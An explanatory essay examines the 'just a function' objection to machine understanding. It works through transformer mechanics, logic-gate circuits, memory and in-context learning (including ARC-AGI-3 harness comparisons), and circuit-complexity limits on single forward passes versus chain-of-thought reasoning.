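# The "just a function" objection to claims that neural networks understand

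## The objection and the terms it uses

The "just a function" objection is an argument against the claim that neural networks, and large language models in particular, understand anything. A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most of them use a kind of neural network called a transformer, which engineers can describe completely as a mathematical function. It takes in numbers, performs a fixed series of arithmetic steps on them, and outputs numbers. People who raise the objection argue that if the machine only maps inputs to outputs, nothing in it could understand a sentence, however good its answers look.

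In everyday argument, the objection is often a single phrase, such as "it's just a function approximator" or "it's just matrix multiplication". Longer versions appear in print. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls a language model "a dense set of numerical rules" that shifts words towards their most plausible neighbours. In a scholarly version, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) define the transformer as a function that maps sequences of symbols to probabilities for the next symbol and has a very large number of adjustable values. They argue that enlarging it "refines a function approximator but does not alter the underlying computation".

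In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from early 2024, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson named the pattern "Justaism", after the words "just a". His examples include "justa next-token predictor", "justa function approximator" and "justa stochastic parrot". Aaronson objects that such phrases conflate what AI systems will be able to do with whether they "truly think". When a commenter on his blog wrote that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilization. This reply counters the inference that a system without real thought will have weak effects, but it gives no reason to believe that GPT does interpret sentences.

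Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, adopt the label "Justaism" and describe two common forms of it. In one, critics dismiss a model because its training objective is simple, and in the other, because it is a machine. Hussain, Mata and Wulff argue that these critics usually fail to name the capacity that the model is supposed to lack. They acknowledge that the label is pejorative, and they don't apply it to critics who offer a substantive theory, such as the philosopher John Searle.

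The function objection overlaps with both forms but is harder to rebut than the slogan about next-token prediction. Hussain and colleagues point out that models often have not learned only to predict the next token, because developers now also train them with human ratings and rule-based rewards. The function objection still applies to these models because they still compute functions.

### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

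A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input, considered apart from how anyone works the output out. For a transformer the rule has this form:

p = f(x; θ)

Here x is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights, written θ, are the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. Different weights give a different function, and training is a search for weights that make the function's outputs fit the training data. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, so they act as constants, like the 3 and the 5 in y = 3x + 5.

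In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the prompt "The cat is on the" to show what happens between input and output. A program first cuts the text into tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, but the program splits rarer ones into pieces. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, and adds information about the token's position.

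The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, the network scores how much each earlier token matters to the current one, then blends information from the high-scoring tokens into the current token's vector. At the final "the", for instance, "cat" and "on" might score highly. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "bat", whose vector may start with features of both sports and animals and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately.

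Much of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, but *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) notes that networks also apply fixed non-linear operations. Without these operations, multiplying by several constant matrices in a row would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, so extra layers would add nothing.

At the end of the stack, the network converts the last vector into a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3 for "mat", 2 for "floor" and 1 for "roof", softmax would give them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass.

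A separate piece of software, the sampler, now draws a token from the list, say "mat". The program appends it to the prompt and runs the whole network again on "The cat is on the mat". This cycle, called the autoregressive loop, continues until the model produces a token that means "stop" or reaches a length limit.

So the word "fixed" applies to less than it may seem to. The same prompt can lead to different replies, because the sampler draws at random from the same probabilities. The same function can also behave very differently on different inputs. For example, if a prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence, the model will tend to continue with a French sentence. Millière and Buckner describe this as a kind of adaptation on the fly that doesn't change the weights.

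### The argument in numbered premises

Written out in full, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A trained transformer computes a fixed function.
2. Nothing that only computes a fixed function understands.
3. So a trained transformer does not understand.

Premise 1 is true in the sense just described, at least while the weights stay fixed. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, though the word "just" tends to obscure this. Premise 2 adds the word "only", which can be read in two ways. A critic may mean that the function captures everything about how the network's outputs depend on its inputs. The transformer then meets the condition, but premise 2 becomes a sweeping claim about every system with a fixed input-output rule, whatever happens inside it. Or the critic may mean that the network computes its function and does nothing along the way that could amount to understanding.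 Premise 2 is then hard to deny, but the critic's description of the transformer already assumes the conclusion. The slogan sounds stronger than it is because a listener can shift from one meaning to the other.

People on opposite sides of the dispute accept premise 1, which is good evidence that the premise alone cannot settle it. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which compares transformers with the brain, describes a language model as a function from inputs to outputs and draws no sceptical conclusion from this. Keller and Eisenmann write that a series of matrix multiplications defines the computation, and that deep networks can approximate any continuous function. They also argue that it is premature to dismiss the possibility that language models understand. Berkeley D-Lab's teaching page *Matrix Multiplication in LLMs* describes the multiplications as "building up layers of understanding",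 though it uses the phrase loosely and does not argue for it. A reader commenting on an essay by Alberto Romero wrote that AI is certainly linear algebra, though it might not be "just" linear algebra.

"Function approximation" is a technical term for adjusting a function's parameters so that its outputs come close to some target. In a language model's first stage of training, the target is the distribution of continuations in the training text. The term applies however rich or poor the resulting computation is.

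A critic could make premise 2 true by definition, by reserving words like "cognition" for human beings. Hussain and colleagues grant that this is logically valid but find it too restrictive, since researchers have learned a good deal by extending such words to other animals. Millière and Buckner say a critic needs evidence that a system of this kind is inherently unable to implement the capacity in question. They call arguing without such evidence the redescription fallacy.

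Some critics go beyond saying that a network is just a function. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that language models track patterns of co-occurrence in text but not truth conditions or causal structure. If they are right, this is a serious reason for doubt. But their claim does not follow from the formula p = f(x; θ), which is true of a network whether or not it tracks causal structure. The claim is about what particular networks have learned, so researchers can test it by examining those networks.

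Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, makes a comparable argument about reasoning, which is narrower than understanding. On the definitions Højer surveys, reasoning is logical and systematic, so rewording a problem without changing its logic should not change a reasoner's answer. Training rewards a match with the data but does not enforce this consistency, so any consistency in the outputs reflects regularities in the data. Højer therefore prefers the statistical term "inference". The argument does supply a bridging premise, and the paper proposes ways to measure how far a model's predictions shift under such rewording. However, the standard may be too strict, because people are also prone to fallacies and illusions, and requiring guaranteed consistency would seem to exclude most human reasoning as well.

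### Fixed mapping, simple parts, no memory

People who say "just a function" have different facts in mind. Some mean that the mapping is fixed, because the weights don't change after training and the network applies the same rule to every input. Højer stresses that the autoregressive loop applies the same model at every step, so a longer answer uses the same rule more times. To conclude from this that the network doesn't understand, one needs the unstated premise that understanding requires a rule that can itself change.

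Others mean that the parts are too simple. They argue that multiplying and adding numbers requires no understanding, so doing a great deal of it requires none either. IBM's *A Microsoft researcher sent some goats on a mission* (2026) reports an example. Adrian de Wynter used the scenario editor of the video game *Age of Empires II* to build logic gates, the basic switches of computing, in which a goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. He wired the gates into a neural network and then described the goats as "agentic", using the vocabulary that researchers often apply to language models.

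De Wynter was objecting to careless language. He had reviewed hundreds of papers over two years, and he found that 57% of them began by assuming that language models have human-like traits. His complaint about method is fair, but the goat example shows that no language model understands only if one also assumes that a system cannot understand when none of its parts does.

The remaining version concerns memory. Højer treats a language model as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. Mathematicians call such a process memoryless, but in Højer's account the state is all the recent text that fits into the model's input, so earlier words in a conversation still affect later ones while they remain in the input. Critics who say a model has no memory usually mean that a conversation doesn't change its weights. Millière and Buckner agree that most architectures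 lack a long-term memory that the model can edit. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) adds that no checking or deliberation takes place between one token and the next. The missing premise is that a system must carry changes forward inside itself in order to understand.

One version of the objection can apply to a model when another does not. The complaints about fixed mappings and missing memory would not apply to a model that updated its weights during every conversation, but that model would still consist of simple arithmetic. A critic who has one version in mind may therefore reasonably be unpersuaded by an answer to another.

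### What "understand" could mean

The conclusion of the argument is as unclear as its second premise. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in philosophy, psychology and computer science, recommends asking whether a particular system understands a particular target. "Transformers cannot understand language" is a claim about an architecture, while "GPT-4 does not understand English" is about one trained network. The answer might also change if that network had access to tools or the internet. Even if an architecture can support a capability, a given model may not have acquired it, and if it has, the capability may not amount to understanding.

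On one account, a system understands if it can answer questions reliably, including unfamiliar ones, and cope when the wording or circumstances change. The objection fails on this account. Performance is a property of the mapping from inputs to outputs, so only the quality of a network's answers can count against it, not the fact that it computes a mapping.

On other accounts, understanding depends on how a system works internally. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One retrieves stored measurements from a table and gets 83% of the test items right. The other calculates the distance from Newton's formula, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who cares about internal models may say that the second program understands falling objects better despite its lower score, because it represents how distance depends on time. Freeborn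 (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defines understanding as having an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

A critic can apply the objection to this sense of the word, but needs evidence about how the network computes its function. Knowing only which function it computes does not provide that evidence. Functional understanding consists of performance and internal models, which cover what a system can do and how it does it. The term leaves conscious experience aside.

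A third sense concerns what words refer to, so that a system understands "strawberry" only if its use of the word is connected to strawberries in the right way. Some philosophers think that training text provides the connection, because many of the people who wrote it had seen and eaten strawberries. Others require perception and action, or an intention to communicate. The objection is badly suited to this dispute too. Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient named Alex from their past conversations, and suppose that conversations with a different, relevantly similar Alex would have left it in the same internal state. The therapist would compute the same function in both cases, so if it understands only the Alex it has met, that is because of its history.

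The remaining sense is conscious grasp, the felt experience of seeing what something means or of knowing what grief is like. The objection is most intuitive here because nothing in a list of weights resembles an experience, but nothing in a wiring diagram of the brain does either. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or of how to measure it. A critic who means this kind of understanding needs an argument that computation cannot produce it. Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating symbols he cannot read, is often taken to provide one. Even if such an argument succeeded, a language model could still have functional understanding.

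## How fixed parts, memory and repetition make a general computer

De Wynter built his goat network out of logic gates, which also make up ordinary computers. Logic gates are a good test for the version of the objection that rests on simple parts, because a reader can trace how a small circuit's parts produce its behavior.

### From one gate to an adder

A NAND gate has two inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The name is short for "not and".

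| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Copies of this one gate can reproduce every Boolean function, meaning every rule that turns a fixed number of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. There are 16 such rules for two inputs and 256 for three. Nand2Tetris' *Boolean Logic*, the opening chapter of a course in which students build a computer from NAND gates, proves this in two steps.

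The proof begins by reducing every rule to And, Or and Not. List all the possible inputs with their outputs, pick out the rows where the output is 1, write an expression that is true of each such row alone, and join these expressions with Or. Take the rule "exactly one of x and y is 1", which engineers call XOR. Its output is 1 in two rows, so the rule becomes (Not x And y) Or (x And Not y). The recipe works for any table, however long. It then remains to build And, Or and Not from NAND:

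- Not x = x NAND x
- x And y = (x NAND y) NAND (x NAND y)
- x Or y = (x NAND x) NAND (y NAND y)

The logic of a gate doesn't depend on its material. Nand2Tetris notes that researchers have built magnetic, optical, hydraulic and pneumatic gates. A gate made of goats on bridges is more unusual, but the same logic applies.

A half adder is a circuit that adds two binary digits, A and B. It needs two outputs, because 1 + 1 is 2, which binary notation writes as 10: a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1. Five NAND gates are enough:

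- Gate 1 = A NAND B
- Gate 2 = A NAND gate 1
- Gate 3 = B NAND gate 1
- Gate 4 = gate 2 NAND gate 3 (the sum digit)
- Gate 5 = gate 1 NAND gate 1 (the carry)

When the circuit adds 1 + 1, inputs A and B are both 1. Gate 1 receives two 1s and outputs 0. Gates 2 and 3 each receive a 1 and that 0, so both output 1. Gate 4 receives two 1s and outputs 0, which is the sum digit. Gate 5 receives gate 1's 0 on both inputs and outputs 1, which is the carry. The carry followed by the sum digit is 10, which is 2 in binary. For 1 + 0, the same gates give a carry of 0 and a sum digit of 1.

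Adding longer numbers requires a circuit that also takes in the carry from the previous column. This circuit, called a full adder, uses nine NAND gates: four for the XOR of the two digits, four for the XOR of that result with the incoming carry, and one to produce the outgoing carry. Thirty-two full adders in a row, each passing its carry to the next, use 288 gates (32 × 9) and can add any two whole numbers up to 4,294,967,295.

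A neural network can contain this kind of circuit. LibreTexts' *Perceptrons* explains how, using the perceptron, an early artificial neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 if it isn't. A perceptron with two weights of −2 and a bias of 3 is a NAND gate, because its total is 3 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and −1 when both are 1. Replacing the half adder's five gates with five of these perceptrons produces a network of identical neurons that adds.

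Transformers use smoother operations than the perceptron's on-off rule, and their weights are set automatically by training, not by hand. LibreTexts presents this automatic training as the radical difference between neural networks and conventional logic gates. An engineer who wires up an adder knows in advance what it will do, whereas researchers have to study a trained network to find out what it has learned.

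### What the adder refutes

The half adder can add, although none of its gates can. So it is a mistake to conclude that a system lacks an ability merely because each of its parts lacks it. Logicians call this the fallacy of composition. Critics commit it if they infer that a transformer understands nothing merely because its arithmetic is simple.

Some inferences from parts to wholes are sound. For example, if no part of a machine contains iron, neither does the machine. A critic could say that understanding works the same way, so a system can't understand unless some of its parts do. Some philosophers hold a similar view about conscious experience. But the claim about understanding needs its own argument, and it would raise the same difficulty for a brain, since a single neuron doesn't seem to understand sentences either.

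The adder gives the other side only limited support. It shows that simple parts do not rule out a complex ability, but it gives no reason to think that any particular network has one. Most ways of connecting five NAND gates do not produce an adder, and Nand2Tetris specifies that the copies must be "wired in a certain way". Whether a network has a complex ability likewise depends on how training has connected its parts.

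Addition is also an easy case, because everyone agrees on what counts as adding and anyone with the wiring diagram can derive that the circuit does it. Researchers might hope to do something similar for functional understanding. A critic who takes "understanding" to mean conscious grasp can accept everything about the adder and still object, but can't base the objection on the simplicity of the parts alone.

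### Feeding the output back

The adder has no memory, so its output depends only on its current inputs, as the probabilities from a single forward pass do. Engineers add memory by connecting a circuit's outputs back to its inputs. Two NAND gates connected this way can store one binary digit.

The two gates, P and Q, each receive an outside signal and the other gate's output. P's outside signal is s, and Q's is r. When s and r are both 1, the pair has two stable arrangements. In the first, P outputs 1, so Q receives two 1s and outputs 0, which keeps P at 1. In the second, P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1. Setting s to 0 for a moment puts the pair in the first arrangement, and setting r to 0 for a moment puts it in the second. So with the same outside signals, P can output 1 or 0 depending on which signal last dropped to 0, even though neither gate has changed.

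A row of such pairs can store a whole number. If this store is connected to the 32-bit adder so that each result becomes one of the two numbers in the next addition, the machine keeps a running total. If the store starts at 0, the inputs 5, 7 and 3 produce 5, 12 and 15. The input 3 produces 15 here but would have produced 3 if it had come first, although the adder follows the same rule each time.

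A processor, the chip that runs a computer's programs, is a much larger circuit of this kind. It repeatedly reads the next instruction from memory, carries it out and stores the result. The instructions are numbers, stored in memory alongside the data. Nisan and Schocken (2003), in *Computer Architecture*, describe the computer as "a fixed hardware platform" with a fixed set of instructions, which programmers can combine into arbitrarily sophisticated programs. Switching from a chess program to a spreadsheet changes the contents of memory but not the circuit. With unlimited memory and time, such a machine would be Turing complete, meaning that it could carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

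The autoregressive loop has the same general shape:

| Computer | Language model in use |
|---|---|
| Processor circuit, which stays the same | Network with fixed weights |
| Memory | Context, the text available to the network |
| Program in memory | Prompt |
| One step of the processor | One forward pass and one draw by the sampler |
| Result stored in memory | Chosen token added to the context |

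Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, likewise describes the context as a working memory of limited size. A single forward pass has no memory, as critics point out, but the system that people talk to is the whole loop. A processor's circuit would also look like a plain mapping to anyone who examined one step and ignored the stored results.

The comparison with a processor is inexact. A processor can overwrite any part of its memory, whereas the basic loop can only add tokens at the end. A processor executes each instruction exactly, but a network produces probabilities for a continuation, and the most likely continuation may not follow the prompt's instructions. Engineers design processors to run programs, but the loop does not guarantee that a trained network will run its prompt as a program, and a network with random weights would not.

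A fixed rule can produce behaviour that keeps changing if it operates on a memory whose contents change. The loop therefore weakens the objection that neural networks are just fixed mappings, but it does not show that any model understands. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model uses its memory well.

### Learning without changing the weights

A model can still adapt to material in its context after training, which researchers call in-context learning. People who say that "the weights never change" often mean to deny that a model can learn anything after training. The prompt of French translations is a weak example of in-context learning, because a model may have seen a lot of French in training, so the prompt might only show it which familiar task to perform. Unfamiliar games are a more demanding test of whether a model can learn from its context.

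ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models. The experiment compared two versions of the harness, the software that surrounds a model and determines what goes into its context.

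The benchmark's official harness deleted the model's private reasoning, or chain of thought, after every move. A chain of thought consists of intermediate tokens that a model writes before its answer and can read back later. The model could still see a record of its past moves with brief notes, but the harness also dropped the oldest material when the context passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's alternative kept the reasoning from one move to the next and, when the context became too long, replaced older material with a summary, which OpenAI calls "compaction".

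On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the alternative. The score measures how efficiently a player uses its moves compared with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The model was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from what remained in its context. Writing more doesn't explain the improvement, because the model produced about one-sixth as many output tokens in the better condition. OpenAI reports that the model had to interpret the game afresh at every move with the official harness, and that it pursued more coherent strategies when its earlier reasoning was available. This is good evidence that a network with fixed weights can work out something about a particular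 game and use it later.

The experiment has weaknesses. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score. It trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official harness may have lowered the score partly by putting the model in unfamiliar conditions. The headline comparison also changed two settings at once. At 38.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol's in-context learning still fell well short of the human average on the same games.

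### One model, two scores

A later test of a stronger model both supports and complicates that result. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, on games outside the public set.

The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Under it, a model carries forward only the visible notes that it chooses to keep. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. The two best scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before acting. A fair comparison holds that setting constant:

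| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with effort at maximum. This complicates OpenAI's explanation of its July result. If the benefit came mainly from keeping long stretches of reasoning, it should shrink when the model reasons little, yet it stayed above 60 percentage points. Perhaps a fuller record of earlier moves matters more than OpenAI suggested. ARC Prize's scores can't show which matters more, because the adapter combines both features and outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning state.

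The notes that Astra kept in the Standard harness are easier to examine. ARC Prize found that they used a compact shorthand for the objects in a game, their rules and the moves still to make. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Another listed three changes to make to a mechanism, in order. Such a list works much like a short program in memory, because one forward pass helps to write it and later passes act on it.

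It seems most accurate to credit the ability behind the higher score to the network and software together, though a critic may credit the harness instead. Neither harness, as ARC Prize describes them, supplies the rules of the games. The adapter keeps and condenses a record of what has already happened, and a network that couldn't use that record would gain nothing from it. People's abilities also depend on tools to some extent, since someone who can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper may be unable to do it in their head.

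Other changes to the surrounding software are less informative about the network. Lin cites a test of factual questions in which GPT-4's accuracy rose by 32.6% to 49.0% when a search system put relevant documents into the prompt. Other people wrote those documents, which might contain the answer outright, whereas the useful extra material in ARC-AGI-3 was mostly a record of the model's own play and reasoning.

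Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so someone who knew only that the network computes a fixed function could not have predicted whether the system would solve most of the benchmark or nearly all of it. Even a near-perfect score would not establish understanding in every sense of the word. The games are deterministic and closed-ended, and ARC Prize says it does not claim Astra is artificial general intelligence.

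### Whether understanding requires lasting memory

A model normally loses what it learned in context when the context ends. If a user explains a new game to a model and then opens a fresh conversation, the model starts again from the same weights. Some products save notes or a user profile and insert them into later prompts, much as people with memory loss use diaries. Lin distinguishes this external memory from both the context and the information stored in the weights. The network itself still hasn't learned anything lasting, and Lin lists persistent learning among the things that human-like understanding would need and current models lack.

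People who have lost most of their ability to learn lasting new information can help test whether understanding requires such learning. In 1953, a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing parts of his brain on both sides, including much of the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of facts and events. Afterwards, Molaison could still hold a conversation, follow instructions and do crossword puzzles. But he forgot new people and events soon after his attention moved elsewhere, and he did not learn to recognise Brenda Milner, a psychologist who worked with him for decades.

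Molaison would soon forget a question he was asked, but it would be very strange to say that he didn't understand it while he was answering it sensibly. His case suggests that a person can understand something without storing it for later. If so, we can't conclude that a model understands nothing in a conversation just because it won't remember the conversation later.

The comparison is limited because Molaison did retain some kinds of learning. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over several days even though he did not remember having practised. The connections in his brain were also changing all the time, perhaps even while he followed a sentence, so his brain did not have fixed weights. A critic could fall back on the claim that understanding requires some physical change in the connections, however brief. That might be true, but the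 critic would need to explain why a change in connections should count when a change in the network's context and internal activity does not.

Molaison had also learned his language before the operation. A language model has an earlier period of learning too, when training on an enormous body of text changed its weights, though critics dispute what that training can teach. But Molaison could not have mastered a new science over several years, because that requires retaining what one learns. Critics are therefore right that a model with fixed weights lacks one important way of gaining understanding, but this doesn't show that it has no understanding to begin with.

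### Systems with memory as functions of their history

Any system with memory can be described as a function if the input includes everything that has happened to it. A critic who objects that a transformer is "just a function" could therefore make the same objection to a system with memory.

Suppose a system is in some state s, which covers everything it retains from the past. When an input x arrives, one fixed rule g determines the next state and another fixed rule h determines the output y:

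next state = g(s, x)

y = h(s, x)

If the system starts in state s₁ and receives inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, its third output is:

y₃ = h(g(g(s₁, x₁), x₂), x₃)

No later state appears on the right-hand side, only the starting state and the inputs. The same substitution works after any number of steps, so for a given starting state there is a function F such that:

yₜ = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

For the machine that keeps a running total, F adds up all the inputs so far. If the process involves chance, as it does when a sampler draws a token, the random draws count as additional inputs. F then assigns one output to each combination of input history and random draws.

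This description would also fit a model that updated its weights during every conversation. Its weights would be part of the state s, and the procedure for updating them would be part of g. If that procedure could also change, it would be part of the state too. Højer's description of a language model as a memoryless Markov chain is equally broad, since any system is memoryless in the mathematical sense if its state includes everything it retains.

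Brains fit the same formula. The starting state is a person's physical condition at birth, and the inputs are everything that has reached the body since then, including light, sound, food and drugs. If what the person does depends only on these things and on chance, it is a function of the starting state, the input history and a random source. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul could deny that nothing else influences behaviour. But this assumption isn't about how brains work, so it doesn't require neurons to be similar to transformers.

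The phrase "is a function" therefore applies to almost everything, including thermostats, adders, language models and people. If being a function of one's inputs in this broad sense ruled out understanding, people would not understand anything either.

The obvious reply is that this rewriting is only formal. A mathematician can write down F for a brain, but no brain looks up its whole history before acting, because most of that history is gone and only its effects remain. A transformer does receive the earlier text as its input, and engineers build it to evaluate p = f(x; θ). On this view, the formula describes how a transformer works, while F is only a notation that a philosopher has imposed on the brain.

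This reply is partly right, because the rewriting does not show that brains and transformers work in similar ways. But the reply changes the objection from whether the system is a function to how it produces its outputs. A critic who makes this reply has to say which feature of the mechanism understanding depends on, and why.

Carrying a state forward is a doubtful candidate for that feature, because whether a transformer does so depends on an engineering choice about speed. When a transformer generates text, engineers usually store intermediate results for the earlier tokens and reuse them, because recomputing them for every new token would be slow. The program then carries a state forward from one token to the next. Without this storage, the program would recompute the same values and, apart from tiny rounding differences, produce the same probabilities more slowly. It is hard to believe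 that whether a model understands a sentence depends on whether the storage is on.

Some theories of consciousness tie experience to feedback among a system's physical parts, so two machines could compute the same function and differ in whether they experience anything. A critic who accepts such a theory would have to examine the chips, because the network's formula is the same for both machines.

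## What a transformer can compute in one pass and in many

Critics who call a transformer a fixed mapping are right about one important limit: it cannot add layers when a question needs more steps. A network with 80 layers applies all 80 in each pass, whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or the outcome of a shell game with a thousand moves. Computer scientists have used circuit complexity theory to work out which problems this limit rules out in a single pass. The same theory explains why a model can gain so much from writing intermediate tokens before it answers.

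### Circuit depth and the one-pass limit

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The half adder has a depth of 3, because a signal can pass through gate 1, gate 2 and gate 4 before the sum digit appears. Depth measures how many steps must happen one after another, unlike size, which is the total number of gates and so the amount of hardware needed. In a row of full adders, a carry may have to travel through every column, so each extra column adds two gates to the longest path. The 32-bit adder has a depth of 68.

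Circuits can be much shallower if their gates accept more inputs. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1, where k is a constant. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates and NOT gates can solve without becoming deeper as the input gets longer. Each input length n has its own circuit, whose size may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that TC0 includes multiplying and dividing long numbers.

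If the circuits for different input lengths could be unrelated, they could encode answers that no algorithm can compute. Theorists therefore often work with uniform TC0, in which a single program with very little memory must generate the circuits for all lengths.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single forward pass can solve only problems in uniform TC0. They assume a fixed number of layers and "log precision", meaning that the bits used to store each number grow in proportion to the logarithm of the prompt's length. The proof rests on the fact that a constant-depth threshold circuit can do the arithmetic of one layer, so stacking a fixed number of these circuits is enough for the whole pass.

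The limit comes from the same design choice that made transformers successful, which is to process all the tokens of a training text at the same time. This parallel design lets engineers train a transformer quickly on enormous amounts of data, but it leaves room for only a few successive steps. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits.

Real networks have less precision than the proof allows, since they store numbers in a fixed number of bits, usually 32, 16 or fewer. Li and colleagues showed that with constant precision, a single pass can compute only what circuits in a smaller class, AC0, can compute. These circuits cannot determine whether an arbitrarily long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

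A critic can fairly cite these results, but they depend on a transformer's depth and precision, which the phrase "just a function" leaves out. They do not follow from the fact that a transformer computes a function, because the problems that one pass cannot solve are themselves functions, with one correct output for each input.

### Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. Swapping positions 1 and 2 turns A B C D E into B A C D E. Swapping positions 2 and 5 then gives B E C D A, and swapping positions 1 and 3 gives C E B D A. The task is to work out the final order after a very long list of swaps.

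The obvious method takes one step per swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand steps. A faster, parallel method works out the combined effect of each neighbouring pair of swaps, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of items, so ten rounds are enough for a thousand swaps. But the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

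NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with logarithmic depth and polynomially many gates. In 1986 David Barrington proved that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. Combining rearrangements of four or fewer objects is easier, because their algebraic structure allows constant-depth shortcuts. If a constant-depth threshold circuit could track five cups through any number of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

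Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller, but nobody has proved it. The claim that one forward pass cannot track the cups depends on this conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal have proved that a pass stays within TC0, but tracking the cups is outside TC0 only if the conjecture is true.

The limit also applies only to inputs that can become arbitrarily long. In a later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any regular language, a class of problems that includes the shell game, on inputs of length n. They concluded that 32 layers are enough for inputs of length 107, and that the 80 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B are enough for about 440,000. Rounding the logarithm up, as the formula requires, reduces these figures to 64 and 262,144. In either case, an 80-layer network with suitable weights could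 follow a very long shell game in a single pass.

### How intermediate tokens lift the limit

A person following a thousand swaps would probably write down the order of the cups after each one, and a model with a chain of thought can do the same. The loop feeds each token back into the network, so every forward pass can start from the latest order and apply a single swap. The number of successive steps then depends on the length of the chain rather than the number of layers.

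Very short chains add no computational power in this theory. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer stays inside TC0 if the number of intermediate tokens is logarithmic in the length of the prompt (under slightly different assumptions about rounding), and Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper gives a similar result. Suppose a prompt has about a thousand tokens and the transformer may write ten intermediate tokens, each either 0 or 1. Only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and select the one the transformer would have written, so it doesn't need the extra depth that computing the tokens one after another would require.

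Longer chains greatly extend what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that with polynomially many intermediate tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a polynomial number of steps. These include sorting a list and solving a system of linear equations. The result requires a small change to the way the network rescales its vectors between layers. These transformers can't go beyond P with such chains because an ordinary computer could carry out each pass, and therefore the whole chain, in polynomial time.

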